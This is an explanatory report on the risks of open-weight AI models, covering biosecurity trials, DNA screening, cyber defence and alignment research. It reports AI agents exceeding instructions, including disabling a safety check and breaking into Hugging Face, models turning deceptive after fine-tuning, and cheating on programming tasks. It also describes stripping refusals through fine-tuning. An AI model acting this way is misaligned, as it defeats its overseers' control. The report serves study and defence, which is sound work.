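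Existing defences include checks on DNA orders, controls on other materials and police surveillance. The Cipher Brief's *25 Years After 9/11, the Next Global Shock Could be Worse* argues that preparing an attack is so complicated that security services should notice it.

The biosecurity study that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed for evidence of marginal risk made no comparison with information already on the internet. Researchers have since made that comparison in a laboratory.

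### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

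For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory for four hours a day. They had safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions for reaching them. The tasks modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. The core tasks, in order, were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

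| Outcome | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The group with models succeeded on the core sequence 0.79 times as often as the group without them. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models either cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so its failure to find a significant difference is weak evidence that there was none.

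The group with models made more partial progress. It succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues later added an analysis that combined the data from all the tasks, and estimated that models multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The best guess is that models help modestly, but the data don't rule out either no help or a good deal of it.

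The trial left out some of what an attacker would have to do, such as finding premises and buying materials. It also couldn't measure whether models would encourage more people to try:

expected successes = number of attempts × chance of success per attempt

If models raised the chance of success by a factor of 1.42 and tripled the number of attempts, successes would rise by a factor of 4.26. Nobody knows how much models change the number of attempts, and a trial that assigns people to a task can't measure it.

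The participants used the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off, which resembles the position of someone running a downloaded model. The best open-weight models have since overtaken those models, and no public laboratory trial seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Models help novices far more with biology on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Models working alone often did better than novices with models. On one test of solving problems in virology experiments, experts averaged 22%, novices with models scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%, according to *How AI tools could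 enable bioterrorism* in the Hindustan Times.

One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the know-how people get from doing experiments rather than reading about them. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because videos show how to carry out the physical steps.

Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis of the trial's transcripts by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the RAND research organisation. Incorrect advice was frequent. In one example, a model from mid-2025 recommends the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to assemble them, while a 2026 model gets both right. If bad advice was the main obstacle, the trial understates what current models can do. But it would take another trial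 to show whether a novice could carry out the correct advice.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the novices without models learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard. However, more than nine in ten participants in both groups failed to complete the whole sequence.

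Automation could eventually reduce the need for hands-on laboratory skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments with DNA. People still built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and helped when equipment failed. The demonstrations didn't involve living cells or test whether a novice could do anything dangerous.

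### What terrorists have done with models

Some terrorists already use AI, though mostly for more ordinary violence. For *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram. They described using major AI systems to study failed attacks, improve bombs and operate captured weapons. Juelich says such uses haven't yet led to the mass-casualty attacks AI safety experts fear, but small gains can add up. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* likewise expects the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

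There is less evidence that terrorists are using altered open-weight models. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, tested more than 130 models. Every model stripped of its refusals failed the tests, but the group found no evidence that terrorists were using the models, apart from one extremist chatbot.

This might mean openness has added little risk so far. Juelich notes that US government investigators got viable attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, so an attacker may not need an altered model. But misuse of hosted models is easier to find, because their providers keep records.

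### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to build a virus from its sequence usually has to buy DNA. A supplier can compare each order with a database of dangerous organisms and toxins, check who the customer is, and hold the order if something looks wrong. This works whichever model the customer consulted, and it catches people who have the knowledge but not the materials.

Screening DNA orders has three obvious gaps. An attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check. A laboratory with a benchtop machine can make DNA without ordering it from a supplier. And screening checks for sequences that resemble known threats, so it could miss an unfamiliar sequence with a similar effect, which a protein model might generate.

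In November 2026 Homeland Security Newswire listed a report from *Science* that the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, to "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts. It also mentioned Radical Numerics, a startup that says its model can recognise natural and AI-engineered pathogens. National rules help most if other countries adopt them too, since DNA is easy to post abroad.

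RAND treats such screening as one layer among several. It also recommends restricting access, detecting misuse, and preparing deterrence and a response, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to prevent misuse and speed up work on vaccines and medicines, but it is too new to have shown results.

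### Finding and repairing flaws in software

Defenders have long used automated tools to find flaws in software. One common method, fuzzing, feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Kapoor and colleagues cite work in which language models helped a popular fuzzing tool test more of a program's code. Models can also suggest repairs and watch running systems for signs of attack.

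Automated repair has advanced since then. In 2025 DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of a contest for systems that find and fix flaws without human help. The entrants found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and repaired 43 of them.

A software fix still has to reach the machines that need it. A browser can update itself overnight, but a hospital may have to take a scanner out of service to update it and check that it still works safely. Some old equipment no longer has a manufacturer to write the update. AI speeds up finding and fixing flaws more than it speeds up installing the fixes, so a surge in discovered flaws could leave the organisations that update slowest worse off.

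Kapoor and colleagues also recommend defence in depth, which means arranging systems so that one flaw doesn't let an intruder into everything. An office computer, for example, needn't have access to the controls of a power station. This protects even against flaws that nobody has found yet.

### Stopping payments and removing images

A bank can stop a fraud even after the victim has been deceived. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the name a customer enters matches the name on the receiving account, and warn the customer if it doesn't. Britain has required banks since 2024 to reimburse most victims who were tricked into making a transfer, which gives banks a reason to block suspicious ones. These checks work whether the scammer used a cloned voice or an email. They do less when the victim ignores the warning or pays in cryptocurrency.

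Abusive images are harder to defend against because the harm starts before anyone can remove them. Kapoor and colleagues examined fake sexual pictures of real people and found a considerable marginal risk from open models. People already made such pictures with Photoshop and simpler AI tools, but someone can adapt an open image generator to a particular person and share the adapted version with others who have no technical skill. The generators can run on a phone, so keeping them out of circulation isn't feasible.

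The remaining defence is to limit the spread of the pictures and of generators adapted to make them. Services such as StopNCII let victims create a digital fingerprint of an image, which participating platforms can use to find copies. Since May 2026 the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. But a newly generated picture has no fingerprint on file, and requests may never reach encrypted chats and anonymous sites.

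### Whether open models favour defenders

The companies that signed the July letter argued that defenders need open models. Whether that makes openness safer depends on who gains more from it, compared with a world in which the same model is available only on its provider's servers:

D_open − D_hosted > A_open − A_hosted

A widely distributed model can help both defenders and attackers. Showing that it helps defenders is not enough to justify distributing it, because a hosted model might help them nearly as much while helping attackers less.

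In cybersecurity, open-weight models offer defenders substantial benefits. Defenders can run one on confidential evidence, as Hugging Face did, without waiting for approval or having their requests refused. They can also inspect their own code and logs, which attackers usually can't. But attackers benefit substantially too, because they gain a model that nobody monitors and need to find only one flaw that defenders haven't fixed. Nobody has measured either benefit well enough to say which is larger. The answer probably differs between a software company that patches in days and a small water utility that patches once a year.

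In biology, defenders gain less from openness, because a provider can give vetted vaccine researchers access to a hosted model. Defence after an attack is also much slower. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that a pathogen could spread around the world before anyone had an effective response. If an outbreak starts with 100 cases and doubles every week, then after w weeks

cases = 100 × 2^w.

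That comes to about 100,000 cases after 10 weeks and 105 million after 20. Real outbreaks slow down as people avoid one another and become immune, but vaccine development is still slow by comparison. Britain authorised the first thoroughly tested Covid-19 vaccine about 47 weeks after scientists published the virus's genome. The Cipher Brief predicts that AI will shorten vaccine development, but even if it halved the time, authorisation would take more than 23 weeks, and most people would wait longer for a dose.

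Defences outside the model can limit a cyberattack after it has begun, because a software company can send a fix to machines the attacker hasn't reached. Most of the protection against a pathogen has to come earlier, from DNA suppliers and investigators who stop someone from making it.

### When a small risk grows

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws. They knew of no attacker who had successfully used one to find flaws this way. They also stated their assumptions, including that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that improving models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders.

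Those assumptions are much less secure now. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Stephen Casper describes models such as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as far better than people at finding flaws and sustaining an attack. He expects an open-weight model to match them by around Christmas 2026. Even if the 2024 judgement and the laboratory trial's findings were right for the models of their day, they may not hold for later ones.

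Critics of open release add that a developer who later decides a model is too dangerous can't withdraw it, because the weights are already public. People may be able to do more with the same model over time as they find better training data, connect it to new tools or gain access to automated laboratories.

However, the marginal risk of a released model can also shrink:

marginal risk at time t = harm possible with the model at t − harm possible without it at t

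The second term rises as other developers publish better models, and an old model may eventually add nothing to what those models offer. Being unable to recall a model therefore matters most when it is clearly more capable than anything already public.

OpenAI used a comparison of this kind for gpt-oss in 2025. As Özcan and colleagues describe, the company fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it wasn't substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. Özcan and colleagues object that the baseline for such comparisons keeps changing, so small increases in risk can still add up.

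### Predicting the first major attack

In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by the Belfer Center in October 2026, Casper and his co-authors imagine that such an attack has happened and ask which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments led to it. They end with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack.

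Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the study counts a terrorist incident as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. He expects the model involved to be either open-weight or hosted with poor safeguards, because a provider that combines all the available controls can make a hosted model very secure.

He thinks such an attack is a credible risk within months or a year or two, if not already. He is more confident about cyberattacks, where recent incidents have shown what models can do, than about biological and chemical attacks, where there is less public research. He expects a period of disruption in cybersecurity but doesn't claim it will be permanent. He describes governments' task as making catastrophes rarer and easier to endure, which includes defences outside the model that limit the damage when prevention fails.

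An attack through a hosted model with the full set of controls would count against Casper's expectation about the source. But after a successful attack, people will be tempted to say that whichever model helped was poorly safeguarded. To test the prediction fairly, someone has to define good safeguards and record which models have them before the attack.

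## What is left for alignment to do

DNA screening, account bans and filtered training data mainly target people who mean harm, but models also do harm when everyone involved means well. Siddiqui and colleagues cite these accidental failures, alongside misuse, as a reason for hard limits on what models can do. However, a hard limit removes an ability, and in many of these cases people need the ability and the model uses it badly.

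### Harms without a malicious user

Someone who asks a model how to stop taking a sedative wants to do it safely. The model can harm this person by sounding certain about a dose it has guessed, or by not warning that stopping suddenly can cause seizures. The model needs its medical knowledge along with a tendency to admit uncertainty and to recommend a doctor when the risk is serious.

Agents can do similar damage through their actions. An agent asked to update the software on a factory's machines might install the new version on all of them at once, whereas a careful engineer would try it on one first. It might also go beyond its instructions, for example by switching off a safety check that is blocking the update. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 went far beyond their instructions, and they ran on hosted models, so this kind of failure isn't limited to open-weight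 models.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried to train better judgement for such cases in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They generated realistic conversations in twelve fields, such as medicine, law and engineering, to test fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. During reinforcement learning, they replaced 5% of the usual data with these conversations and rewarded the model for showing the traits. On 44 of 53 independent tests, the resulting model did better than one trained only on the usual data. Its average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points, though it did significantly worse on three.

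The training carried over between subjects. When the extra conversations were only about health, the model's score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks still rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Rewarding general helpfulness on the full set of conversations produced no significant improvement. The model also became more cautious, refusing 2.7% of everyday requests instead of 1.5%. OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, so the results need independent confirmation, but they suggest that a disposition learned in one subject can affect a model's behaviour in many others.

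### Knowledge and propensity

O'Brien and colleagues kept dangerous biology out of a model by filtering, but other researchers had found that filtering out toxic text could make a model easier to manipulate. O'Brien's team explains this apparent contradiction by distinguishing knowledge, such as how a virus evades antibodies, from propensities, such as a tendency to explain this to anyone who asks.

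O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts because only a small share of the training documents contain them, so removing those documents leaves a gap in what the model knows. Being rude or complying with a harmful request requires no rare information. A model can learn to comply from any text in which one person answers another's question, and no developer could filter out all such text. They present this explanation as speculation, and it rests largely on two experiments with harmful and toxic text.

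### Learning from bad examples

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether a model that has seen toxic language is easier to steer away from it. A language model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions in its internal activity, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. They measure the overlap for concept i as

E_i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j.

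Here v_i is a direction of length one that represents concept i. The product is 0 if two directions are at right angles and 1 if they coincide. If the directions for toxicity and politics nearly coincide, pushing a model away from toxicity will also damage its ability to discuss politics. In a toy network, patterns that were rare in training overlapped more with others, and the overlap fell as the researchers added examples.

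They then trained models with one billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They tried several ways of making the finished models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from the toxic direction as it runs. Another was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. An automated tool rated the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100.

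| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Polite instructions in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the model trained without it when both were untreated, but less toxic after any of the treatments. Weak steering hardly affected its general ability to predict text, but strong steering noticeably reduced it. Toxic text helped steering most when it made up about 10% of the training data, though this figure may differ for larger models.

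These results are less encouraging for an open-weight model. Steering happens while the model runs, so anyone running a downloaded copy can leave it out. That leaves them with the model that scores 49.5, whereas training on clean data would have given them one that scores 41.4. DPO changes the weights, so its effect remains in a downloaded copy, but Li and colleagues cite evidence that someone can override it by shifting the model's internal activity. Training on toxic data could therefore make a released model more pleasant to use as intended, but worse if someone removes or overrides these controls.

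Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, kept much of the harmful material but changed how they presented it to their models. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and had a language model rewrite moderately harmful passages to include explanations of the danger. They turned the worst passages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, then turned those conversations into moral lessons. They also inserted warning tags into harmful text.

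After ordinary safety training, the models in the comparison refused nearly all harmful requests. Differences appeared after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems unrelated to safety. The table gives the results for models with 1.7 billion parameters. Each row from the third onwards adds to the one before.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training |
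|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Adding rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| Adding refusals | 25.1% |
| Adding moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Adding warning tags | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think this is because the model had never seen harmful text and so hadn't learned how to respond to it. But the safest text was also a narrower sample of the web, which may explain some of the five-point rise. The drop from 43.8% to 20.0% is stronger evidence that explaining and refusing harmful material works better than filtering it out.

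The warning tags were much less effective when the researchers introduced them only in later fine-tuning, and about 30% of harmful requests still succeeded. The tags also make it possible to discard, at run time, continuations that seem likely to lead to harmful text. As with steering, whoever runs the model can switch this safeguard off.

To test their conjecture, O'Brien and colleagues attacked a filtered and an unfiltered model from this project. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful requests with matching answers. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to this fine-tuning, and it was much easier to manipulate with prompts that contained examples of harmful answers. This fits the conjecture. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models fit it too, since they lacked knowledge and learned to refuse medical questions. However, the biology models were four times as large as the ones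 in this test, so the subject of the filter wasn't the only difference. O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming that the result holds for large models.

### Losing good behaviour by accident

Anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model can remove much of its safety training by accident, as the mathematics problems in Maini and colleagues' experiment illustrate. Qi and colleagues showed this in 2023, and newer models can still fail in this way. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) used DPO to train a Llama 3.1 model until it complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard test. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, the model complied with 67% of the requests. Fine-tuning on 5,000 examples raised this by less than one percentage point.

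The researchers did the safety training themselves, and a developer's more extensive training might withstand more fine-tuning. But a clinic that fine-tunes a model on its own letters could easily use more than 100 examples. The model would get better at writing letters, and nobody at the clinic would have a reason to check whether it still refused harmful requests.

Fine-tuning can also spread bad behaviour from one subject to others. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code began to misbehave on questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Jagadeesh and colleagues list harmful advice, deception and sabotage of safety research among the results in this and later studies. A company could cause this by fine-tuning a model on its own old code without knowing that the code was full of security flaws.

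One explanation is that a pretrained model can imitate many kinds of character, and later training makes one of them dominant. Examples of careless work would then favour a careless or malicious character, who behaves badly in every subject. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite supporting work by Wang and colleagues (2025), who found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to toxic characters. Pushing the model along these directions increased misbehaviour on a wide range of tasks.

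The spread may be avoidable, because *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that it often begins only after a model has learned its task. In one case, 40 steps of training on insecure code led to misbehaviour on unrelated questions, but stopping after eight steps preserved both the model's performance on the task and its alignment. In some other cases, keeping the model aligned meant stopping at 75% to 87% of full progress on the task. To use this remedy, a company has to know that it should test the model on subjects unrelated to its own work, and then run those tests.

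### Making dispositions last

If later training so easily undoes good behaviour, a developer could try to establish it earlier. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) notes that pretraining data contains a lot of text about AI systems that deceive or attack people. A model told that it is an AI assistant may then behave like the systems in that text. The paper also cites Ji and colleagues (2025), who found that models tend to revert to habits from pretraining, which would make it important that those habits are good.

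Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. For one version, they generated millions of stories, articles and lectures in which an AI has a tempting opportunity to misbehave and decides against it. These made up about 1% of the training text. They then tested the models on 4,174 situations, each with one good and one bad course of action.

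On questions for which the researchers had generated matching stories, the ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model trained on those stories chose it 9% of the time. On questions without matching stories, the rates were 40% and 6%, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. Adding the stories only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit. The finished models scored two to four percentage points lower on general tests.

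Filtering out discussion of AI also reduced bad choices, from 45% to 31%. This complicates O'Brien and colleagues' conjecture, because here a filter weakened a propensity. But good examples worked much better, and after further safety training, adding the filter to the good examples brought almost no extra benefit.

The benefit of the good examples lasted through that safety training. With a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34% of the time, and the model trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, and the rates hardly changed. That is far more training than the 100 examples that broke the Llama model's refusals, but it was a gentler test because the multiple-choice questions were already in the pretraining data and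 the researchers measured which action a model would choose, not whether it would refuse a harmful request.

Harmful fine-tuning did undo the effect. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All of the models began to misbehave on other subjects, and those first trained on good examples were no more resistant than the rest. One model from that group, after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

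Jagadeesh and colleagues had better results with reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice and measured how far the models' scores fell on tests of medical and general behaviour.

| Test | Fall without the trait training | Fall with the trait training |
|---|---|---|
| Health answers | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Health answers, professional test | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misbehaviour | 0.36 | 0.08 |
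| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait training greatly reduced the spread of bad behaviour to other subjects but did little to stop the medical advice from getting worse. The comparison model hadn't gone through reinforcement learning, so Jagadeesh and colleagues can't tell whether the reduction came from the traits or whether any long course of reinforcement learning would have produced it.

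This kind of durability helps a company that fine-tunes a model on flawed data, because the damage stays mostly within one subject. It does little to stop an attacker who wants help with one crime and doesn't care whether the model remains honest about everything else.

### Whom alignment still protects

Alignment helps most when people run a released model unchanged, and it can also discourage someone who asks for something harmful on impulse. People who adapt a model keep only part of this protection, and they can't tell how much without testing. Developers could help by publishing their behavioural tests with the weights, so that a clinic or a software company could rerun them after fine-tuning. People who want fewer refusals for legitimate reasons need these tests most. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* gives the hypothetical example of a defence ministry that fine-tunes a model to refuse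 less often and ends up with one that deceives its users. A security team that downloads a model someone else has altered takes a similar risk, without having seen how it was trained.

Alignment offers very little protection against someone who deliberately changes the weights. Training against simulated attackers, as in TAR, has barely strengthened refusals, and the methods for building good dispositions can also build bad ones. When Tice and colleagues added stories about misbehaving AI late in pretraining, their models chose the bad action more often. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should therefore count alignment as protection for people who use or adapt the model in good faith, and assume that a determined attacker will have an unaligned copy.

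## How safety could be shown before release

If determined attackers will remove an open-weight model's alignment, developers have to remove it first and test the result to learn how dangerous the model is. Most developers have instead tested the model as shipped and reported how often it refuses harmful requests. From those tests they can learn what ordinary users will experience, but very little about what an attacker could get from the same weights.

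Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, have measured how misleading the usual test can be. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate a model's effective dangerous capability as

E = accuracy × compliance.

Accuracy is the share of WMDP questions the model gets right, and compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests it agrees to answer. The safety gap is the difference in E between a model without its safeguards and the same model as shipped.

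They tested Llama 3 models with between one billion and 405 billion parameters. Accuracy in biology rose from about 55% in the smallest to about 85% in the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Compliance changed enormously. Most of the models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests as shipped, and with up to 95% afterwards. If the 95% rate applied at both ends of the range, the stripped models would have these scores:

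smallest: 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.52

largest: 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81

At 5% compliance, the same two models score 0.03 and 0.04, so testing only the shipped versions would have shown almost no increase in danger with model size.

The measure also understates how fast the gap grows, because accuracy includes lucky guesses. A model with no knowledge of biology would get 25% of the questions right by guessing and, at 95% compliance, would score 0.24. If accuracy is rescaled so that guessing counts as zero and a perfect score as one, the smallest model's accuracy is (0.55 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.40 and the largest model's is 0.80, twice as high.

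E is still only a rough proxy, because accuracy and compliance come from different sets of questions. A model could comply with a dangerous request but answer it badly. One of the two methods of removing safeguards also made answers to harmless questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, though the other did not. Dombrowski and colleagues tested only two families of models, neither with safeguards designed to resist tampering. Their toolkit only gets a model to use knowledge it already has, whereas an attacker with money could try to train it to know more.

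### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its staff tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who had skilled engineers, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods, which few attackers could match.

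The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, with access to a web browser, and another to be as good as possible at hacking. They mainly compared these versions with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

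The biology version improved a good deal. On long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts' score of roughly 20%. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of four biology tests and lower on the other three. In SecureBio's own tests, the two models were about equal on average.

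OpenAI also compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three other open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable, but on most tests at least one of the others came close. It had a clear lead only on a test built from unpublished laboratory procedures. OpenAI hadn't fine-tuned the other models, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what they could already do.

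Training for hacking raised the score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without help. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools. They estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker looking for flaws in a private copy of some software could make that many attempts, but somebody would probably notice them on a live system.

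These results supported release. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss didn't reach the High threshold for biological, chemical or cyber risk even after this fine-tuning. OpenAI also concluded that releasing it wouldn't significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. The first conclusion concerns absolute risk, while the second concerns marginal risk, which depends on what other companies had already published.

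### What the test left open

OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided whether its own model had passed. It asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method, and adopted 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. This is more outside scrutiny than most open-weight models get, but no independent party repeated the fine-tuning.

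The test may also have underestimated what an attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues say their training data was fairly small and their tools fairly simple. They didn't try adding back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out, which they think might have helped further. The filtering seems to have made little difference, though. OpenAI had roughly halved several of its biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI hadn't cut this way. This doesn't contradict the better results in *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the text on a subject is much milder than removing it.

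OpenAI began its test by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while the test was still under way, and their strong results became part of the case for release. The same gpt-oss weights therefore appeared to add less risk at the end of the test than at the beginning.

The margin below o3 was also narrow. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* notes that gpt-oss-120b was 1.2 percentage points behind OpenAI's frontier hosted model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Wallace and colleagues used a slightly earlier version of the model and found that the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on a similar test. Differences this small could be noise. Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, because small increases can add up over a series of releases.

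### What an argument from inability has to show

In industries such as nuclear power, operators write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues applied the idea to AI in 2024. In the simplest kind of case they described, an argument from inability, developers argue that a model can't cause a given catastrophe whatever it or its users try to do. For open weights, the argument has to cover every model an attacker could make from them.

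Such an argument needs five parts:

1. It has to name the threat, including who the attackers are and what help they need. "The model is safe in biology" is too vague to test.
2. It has to state a budget for the attacker, covering money, skill, data and time. Since altered models are easy to copy, the budget should be that of the best-equipped group likely to share its results.
3. It has to estimate the recovery cost from serious attempts to restore the ability. Several teams should try different methods, because a defence that survives one often fails against another.
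4. It has to cover what the model can do with a web browser, specialised software and documents that the attacker supplies.
5. It has to leave a margin for better techniques, since the developer can't strengthen the safeguards after release.

If R₁, R₂ and so on are the costs of the different ways to restore the ability, B is the attacker's budget and m is the safety margin, the developer has to show that

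the smallest of R₁, R₂, … > m × B.

Showing that retraining costs a million dollars is no help if supplying the right papers costs a thousand.

### An imagined filtered model

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer has left research on how animal viruses adapt to people out of a model's training data. The developer is concerned about a small group with some biology training and $50,000 that wants to use the model to find out why its experiments fail. The developer compares the filtered model with an unfiltered one and decides that the group would get dangerous help if it recovered 70% of the difference in capability.

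| Method | Cost | Share of the difference recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | $200,000 for text, $20,000 for computing | 90% |
| Papers in the prompt | $1,000 | 40% |
| Web search | $100 | 30% |

Only retraining passes the 70% mark. It costs $220,000, or 4.4 times the group's budget, so the argument holds on the day of release.

The protection weakens over time. If the cost of retraining halves every year, it will fall to $50,000 after log₂(4.4) = 2.1 years. Better software for finding and organising papers could also raise the second figure without changing the weights. If that figure rose by 15 percentage points a year, it would reach 70% after two years, and the cheapest method would then cost $1,000. The developer can therefore claim at most about two years of protection, and should leave a margin in case progress is faster.

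The table also shows that the argument depends heavily on the 70% mark. If 40% were enough to be dangerous, the argument would fail. So the developer would need evidence about what novices can do with partial help, and the trial with 153 novices shows how hard that is to get.

Sharing is a bigger problem, because any group with $220,000 could restore the missing ability and post the result. The developer would have to show that nobody with that much money would both want the ability and publish it, which would be hard for a model with millions of users. A more credible argument would require that restoring the ability either cost more than anyone except governments and large companies could afford, or depend on text that only a few trusted laboratories have. Even then, the argument would not cover the same model's ability to find flaws in software.

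### Problems researchers have yet to solve

No developer can yet make this argument with much confidence. Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, several of which concern how to test for tampering. There is no standard set of attacks, and trying every plausible one would take too many resources. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also says it is unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

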